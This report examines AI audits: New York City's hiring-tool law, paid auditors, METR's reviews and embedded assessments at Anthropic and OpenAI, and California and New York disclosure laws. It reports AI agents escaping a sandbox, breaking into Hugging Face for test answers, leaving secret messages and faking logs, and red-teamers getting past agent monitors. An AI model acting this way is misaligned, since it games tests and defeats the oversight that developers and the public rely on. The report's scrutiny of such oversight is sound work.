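DCWP otherwise relied on complaints, and people had trouble making them. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP's guidance also asks people to give the name and type of the tool and explain the suspected violation. Applicants will rarely know that an employer used a tool if it sent them no notice, so employers that don't send notices are less likely to face complaints.

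Accounts differ on whether DCWP can investigate without first receiving a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to do so. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the city rarely used it. The review of the 32 companies suggests that DCWP could at least read published audits without waiting for a complaint.

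DCWP replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to handle complaints better, review audits more closely and get more help from the city's technology office. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. This leaves the main weakness in place, because the department's best evidence that employers comply is the low number of complaints.

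The city has since become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November alert, describes a new commissioner who came from federal consumer protection, a larger budget and staff, and a new research division. It lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. More staff could solve the enforcement problem, but the law would still exempt many tools and require little of the rest.

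### Who pays the auditor

Local Law 144 bars auditors who helped build or use the tool, work for the employer or the software company, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or the software company can choose the auditor and pay the fee, and DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors.

Many of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed had worked with their clients before, and some also sold them advice. Two thought the fee itself might weaken their independence. Others saw a benefit in working closely with a client, because it could improve the client's record-keeping and so make a better audit possible. In a few early cases, another department of the employer's own company did the audit, which the employer considered independent enough.

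The best evidence on paid auditors comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized trial of changes to this system, which Raji and colleagues cite in arguing for independent AI audits. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

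The trial shows that auditors respond to incentives and that honest audits can change what companies do. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund. A city that paid auditors from a fund but never rechecked their work might see a smaller effect.

The result also depends on conditions that New York lacks. In Gujarat, a second inspector could measure the same chimney and show that the first report was false. Auditors of hiring tools have more choice over which data to use, so they may not need to lie to produce a favorable report. One told Groves and colleagues that the city gives almost no guidance on how to sample data, so an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Changing how auditors are paid would reduce the temptation to do so, but an inspector could prove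 little until the city specified which data an audit must use. New York also lacks a legal limit like the one factories in Gujarat had to meet, which meant that an honest report could get them into trouble with the regulator.

Another obstacle for honest auditors is that the law binds employers, while the software company often holds the data and is the only one that can repair the tool. Groves and colleagues heard of software companies that withheld data and of confidentiality agreements that blocked access. One client had no records of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women. Auditors need larger samples and deeper access, but they may not get either unless the law gives them the right to demand it.

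The European Union also has companies pay for their own audits, but it adds duties after the audit. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) mentions the EU's Digital Services Act as another law that requires yearly independent audits. The audit requirement covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, the auditor must give an overall opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. After either of the last two, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't and what it will do instead. The audit report also goes to regulators, who can investigate and impose fines.

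These duties address the gap in New York, where an employer can publish a bad audit result and keep using the tool. They don't remove the conflict of interest, and a written reply to a recommendation doesn't prove that the problem was fixed.

### Audits that led to changes

Some audits have had clear effects without a law like New York's. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that guessed people's gender from photographs, using 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from African and European countries. Products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

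Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). By then, the three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women. The gap between the two groups of companies suggests that the audit made a difference, though products throughout the industry may also have been improving.

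Buolamwini and Gebru could test the software without the companies' permission because anyone could submit photographs to it. They chose the test images, knew the correct answer for each one, and named the companies, which could fix their own products. An outsider can't easily test a hiring tool this way, because she would have to submit applications through an employer, and people may disagree about who deserved an interview.

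The case of the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, shows what an audit can do when the organization cooperates. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a simple formula to help decide which students to check for wrongly claimed grants. It gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, were in vocational education or lived near their parents. Ethnicity was not a criterion, but together these criteria singled out students with a non-European migration background more often than others. The formula scored more than 350,000 students, and the bias went unnoticed for over ten years.

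Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organization where several of Holstege's coauthors work, examined the formula in 2023. DUO supplied data on the students but had no records of their ethnic background, which privacy law restricts. The national statistics office provided totals by country of birth and origin, so the auditors could compare how often each group received a high risk score without learning any individual student's background. In 2024, the Dutch government apologized for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

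The audit probably wasn't the only cause of the apology, but it had what New York's audits usually lack: complete records from the organization, background data from a source the organization didn't control, and a government with the authority to act on the result. The compensation also extended the remedy to past decisions.

Holstege and colleagues later tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on ethnicity. Their tool starts with all students in one group and keeps splitting off groups that differ in how often the formula rated them high risk. It then uses separate data to check whether the most unusual group differs from everyone else. For 2014 and 2019, that group contained more vocational students and more students who lived near their parents.

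This result matches the pattern in the first audit, which is unsurprising because the formula used those same criteria to set the scores. The tool couldn't show that these students more often came from migrant families. Holstege and colleagues therefore present the tool as a starting point for human experts, who would have to recognize what living near one's parents might be a proxy for and decide whether the agency had a good reason to use it.

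## Independent scrutiny of frontier developers

The Dutch auditors examined a simple formula and had complete records of whom it had singled out. An auditor of a frontier developer has to examine a whole company, which keeps much of the evidence secret and may change its models before the audit ends. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless let a few outside groups work inside their offices, though the two companies set considerably different terms.

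### Why a company is harder to audit than a hiring tool

New York's auditors calculate selection rates for one product, while Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended behavior, theft of models or user data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. These risks depend on the company's hardware and management as well as its software. A chatbot that always refuses to help with a cyberattack may pass every test, but those tests don't show whether a thief could copy the model or what a less restricted version is doing on the company's own computers.

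Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers' intentions, criticizes this practice in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that such tests could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on whether the company monitors every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. And any test is less useful if the model behaves differently during testing.

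Secrecy makes audit results harder to check. Anyone can recalculate an impact ratio from the published counts, but a frontier developer's evidence includes training methods and weaknesses in its defenses, which companies won't publish and sometimes shouldn't. The public therefore has to rely on the auditor's judgment about evidence it can't see.

A yearly audit, like New York's, would also be out of date for most of the year. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as management, periodically, and again after a major release or a serious incident. Automated checks would track whatever changes daily.

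### The four assurance levels

A statement that "independent experts" reviewed a model could mean that they spent a week asking it questions or three months reading the company's records. Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels are meant to make that difference clear.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What she can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely what the company tells her | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
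| 2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company as a whole handles its risks | Proposed near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions still, across more of the company | The same, with more confidence, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough checks of her own to expose a company that is hiding something | That the company has not deceived her about anything important | Not yet feasible |

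Suppose a developer claims to monitor everything its AI agents do on its internal systems. At the first level, an auditor might read the company's description of the monitoring and test it on examples the company provides. At the second, she might choose her own examples from the logs and interview the staff who respond to alarms. She could rule out a second, undisclosed set of agents only at the fourth level. The level describes how far to trust her conclusion, whether she finds the monitoring good or bad.

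Several of the paper's many authors work for organizations that review frontier developers, including Apollo Research and the nonprofit METR. These organizations might benefit if audits became standard, but the paper puts even the best of their current work on the lowest level.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A reviewer of such a report has no fixed threshold like the four-fifths rule to apply, and must judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

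In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on whether its models could automate research and development. Anthropic had rated the risk of a resulting catastrophe as very low, based partly on a staff survey about using the model. METR objected that the survey was too small and poorly framed, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also said Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

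METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the review seems to have improved the document, though it didn't change the rating.

Anthropic's next report, in August, ran to 186 pages and raised its rating of the risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, that severe undetected misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the damage.

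Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After they saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, its monitoring also looked weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

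The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement itself. Safeguards that work for one model may also work for its successor, but the argument that a model isn't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe weakens with every improvement. The review was also light, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could criticize the evidence in it but had little chance of finding evidence that Anthropic had missed.

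For its next assessment, METR examined Anthropic itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Their work totaled roughly 140 working days, compared with 18 for the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI.

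To estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR used an index that combines many benchmark scores and compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth before. The newer rate was 1.9 times the older one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR had criticized the February report for overlooking this kind of acceleration, which falls short of full automation.

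METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had substantially sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a speed-up factor slightly below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out this uncertainty, and only someone with both versions could have noticed the omission.

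In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Outside scrutiny can also expose mistakes before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models did, for cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff assembling material for METR, an outside reviewer, came across transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It might have found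 the fourth case later if it hadn't had to prepare records for METR.

Other reviewers test a safeguard by attacking it. METR lists two such exercises among its 2026 publications. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. In the other, a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises turned up several new weaknesses. This is the strongest evidence that outsiders can find what a company has missed, because an undetected attack shows that the monitor failed, regardless of the company's written arguments.

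### The dispute over redaction

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its estimate of the speed-up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence for them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

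Earlier reviews left out much less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but did neither. The assessment with the deepest access left out the most, probably because a reviewer who sees more secrets has more to omit, and competitors want to know how fast a company is progressing.

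In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it keeps some information secret because it could help malicious actors, and other information, such as details of computing and training, because it is commercially sensitive. It justified the November redactions by saying they removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. If faster AI development is dangerous, as Anthropic's chief executive argues, this could also be a safety reason. But a company that only cared about staying ahead would want the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell the motive from what is missing.

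A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full version. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4, conceding that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and calling this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He accepted a case for withholding the material from the public but not from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety.

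Byrne's answer is good because the risk of helping competitors comes mainly from publication. Anthropic could still reply that every additional reader makes a leak more likely. METR itself reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. That risk is a reason to limit the number of readers and set strict rules, but not to exclude everyone outside the company and its chosen reviewer. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted audits to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

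People are drawing large conclusions from only the published part of the evidence. In the newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation could put AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away. METR's published numbers range from hardly any acceleration to nearly a tripling. The unpublished evidence might make that forecast look more or less likely, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations even for the researchers who saw it.

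### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies now let outsiders work on their premises. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

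In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access. The agreements announced in November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* offer less. They cover four organizations, each examining an agreed subject: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research, for example, will look at whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

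| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, with ongoing access | Apollo Research: six people for four months. Transluce: a six-week pilot |
| Access | "Employee-like" use of internal tools | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the subject |
| Veto over publication | None | No general veto, but Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
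| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information and for a delay |
| Payment | None for the acceleration assessment, but free use of AI models | None for Transluce, but OpenAI covers computing costs |

The ban on discussing internal models looks like the most damaging restriction. Apollo Research argued for embedded evaluators on the grounds that some of the worst risks may appear inside a company long before a release. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms that Transluce staff will see at least one internal model, but the public will read only about released ones. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than sending them only to the managers whose work Transluce is assessing. Transluce can also take disputes over access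 or redactions to the committee.

Another restriction covers what OpenAI employees tell assessors from Apollo Research. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can publish an employee's claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, the assessors might be able to establish this from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo Research may say that it refused and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but it also gives the company some influence over whether employees' reports, which are often the first sign of trouble, can be published.

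The outside assessors can't easily learn what OpenAI employees say informally. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessing organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what a reviewer has overlooked.

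OpenAI answers that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it has agreed with OpenAI to plan a broader assessment for early 2027. The criticism may understate the task OpenAI gave METR, which is to look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

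Goodfire, by contrast, will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't an audit in any useful sense, because nobody outside the company gets a verdict on them.

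At both companies, a reviewer's most valuable right may be to explain what it couldn't do. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. A company that refuses a reasonable request will then at least have to do so in public. Readers still won't learn what was in the refused records, but they can lower their confidence accordingly, which the assurance levels are supposed to help them do.

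### Too few evaluators, and how independent they are

METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its pilot study in early 2026 covered Google and Meta as well. A reviewer that works at several companies can compare them, but it may also miss the same problems at each one.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks the necessary independence, staff and authority. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

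The conflict doesn't seem to come from fees. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But a company can still withdraw access from a reviewer it doesn't pay. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that independence requires the freedom to judge and publish, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and the security to continue. They studied 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but depended on others for computing or access to models were at most partly independent.

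METR is much richer than most of the groups in that study, but it has the same problem with access. It can choose good questions and publish unwelcome answers, but the company controls access to the models, logs and employees. The evidence so far is mixed on whether this affects METR's judgment. METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic's methods in public and in detail, but it has also agreed with Anthropic's risk rating in each of the three reviews described here. The ratings may simply have been right, and the published material can't settle whether METR's dependence on the company influenced its conclusions.

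More evaluators would help, but they are hard to find. The job requires a good understanding of frontier models, and most people who have it work for the companies that make them or have friends who do. Adan and colleagues also found that evaluation capacity is concentrated in a few countries. In a 2025 exercise by government AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers designed tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and its analysis. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' article that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

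The shortage of qualified evaluators also weakens the law, because the EU's Code of Practice excuses companies that can't find one. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program for auditors and a body to supervise them, modeled on the US board that oversees public company auditors. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient reviewer. Accreditation might slow the field's growth at first, but without it, the quickest way to relieve the shortage is to lower the standards for auditors.

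### No power to stop a release

None of these reviewers could have stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from releasing a model or using it internally. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a government, and a bank can't make them leave. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

Timing weakens the reviews further. METR gave its verdict on the February report in May, after the model it covered, Claude Opus 4.6, had been released. Its verdicts on the models Anthropic had in mid-July came in October and November. If METR had concluded that the risk was high, people would already have been using the models for months. METR does test some models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but an early warning only helps if the company chooses to act on it.

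A caseworker who notices that the system has counted an applicant's wages twice can change the refusal before it goes out. By contrast, when METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, it could publish its reasons, but Anthropic decided how to respond. That will remain the company's decision until one of the proposals for compulsory outside testing becomes law, unless the company binds itself in advance to delay a model when a reviewer objects.

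## What disclosure duties have produced

Anthropic chose to let METR into its offices. A disclosure duty removes part of that choice, because the state can fine a company that withholds required information. California's SB 53, the first such law for frontier developers in the United States, took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies have since published many documents, but nobody was required to report the year's best-known AI accident.

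### What California requires

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which places most duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects. But a company must follow the framework it publishes, so what used to be a voluntary promise is now a legal obligation.

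With each new model, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years so that an investigator could check it.

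Disclosures about models that a company uses only internally are more private. The company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it sets. Only officials with a specific need may read these summaries, and the public can't request them.

Developers must also report any "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

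- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this kills or injures someone;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

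A thief could therefore copy a company's most dangerous model without triggering a report, provided nobody got hurt. The law's whistleblower section defines the same incident more broadly, including property damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

Incident reports filed under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the state will begin publishing anonymized yearly summaries of them by January 2027. Only the state's attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, although employees who monitor safety risks can bring their own suits under its whistleblower rules. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law classes as "large".

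### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". The legislature then brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that these reports are also exempt from public records law. The version Hochul first signed set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

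A new office in New York's financial regulator will run the system, and it can write rules, so it could tighten the duties without waiting for the legislature (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office is still small. Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire only in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. In November, the state's attorney general set up a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York City's hiring law suffered because officials mostly waited for complaints, so dedicated staff could make a real difference.

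Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), signatories must assess their safety frameworks at least once a year and give the EU's AI Office every update within five business days, along with a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. California gives a company 30 days to publish a materially changed framework and a justification for the change.

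### A complaint about a broken promise

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, a month after it took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework called for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

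OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

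If OpenAI's approach is acceptable, a company can decide what a promise means when it would otherwise have to keep it. SB 53 might not allow that, because its good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not failure to follow a framework. A court that agreed with the Midas Project's reading could find a violation even if OpenAI sincerely believed its own. But the Midas Project can't take the case to court, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Ten months later, California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53.

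### The incident that fell outside the law

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected the test environment to the internet, got out, and apparently went looking for the test answers in Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and announced it days before OpenAI did.

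An official from the Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. KQED also reports that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

That exclusion covers only deception during a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. According to Mission Local, the agents also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. A lawyer could argue that this conduct counted, although the state would still have to show that it materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgment first, much as employers in New York City decide for themselves whether the hiring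 law covers them.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". That is hard to find out because the reports are confidential. If the state's first summary lists no incidents, readers won't know whether there were none, companies failed to report them, or they all fell below the reporting threshold. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has announced an investigation into the break-in, and it could uncover facts that the reporting duty did not.

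OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That would have covered the Hugging Face episode. It probably wouldn't have covered another episode OpenAI disclosed the same week, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, because the model got past OpenAI's own security. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors.

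### How often companies change their promises silently

A framework can hold a company to its commitments only if outsiders notice when those commitments change. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had revised theirs, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how binding it was (for example, by replacing "must" with "may"), what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

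The next step was to read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and ask whether a reader would learn about each change from it. Zhu called a change announced if the account identified it and its direction, partially announced if it named the commitment or its general subject but not what had happened to it, and silent if it mentioned neither. If M is the number of material changes, P the number partially announced and S the number that were silent, the silent revision rate has two versions:

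strict rate = (S + P) ÷ M

lenient rate = S ÷ M

When OpenAI revised its framework, it made 42 material changes. It announced 18, partially announced 14 and left out 10, so the strict rate is 24 ÷ 42, or 57%, and the lenient rate is 10 ÷ 42, or 24%. The results for all eight revisions that came with an account are as follows:

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
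|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
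| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of its revisions at all and so has no rate.

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the existing commitments that changed became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. This figure excludes 173 new commitments. Counting each of those as a strengthening would lower the share to just under half of all changes, but that would be generous, because a new promise to publish a summary hardly makes up for dropping a promise to run a test.

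Companies were also quieter about loosening a commitment than about tightening one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu calculates that a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but the calculation treats changes in the same revision as independent, which they aren't. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds used to refer to AI research speeding up to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. The new version mentions only "historical rates", while the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its definitions. An outsider could have compared an estimate like METR's with the old threshold but would struggle to compare it with the new one.

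None of this proves that companies hide changes deliberately. The people who write a changelog may summarize a revision's themes and overlook individual sentences, or they may emphasize additions because they are proudest of them.

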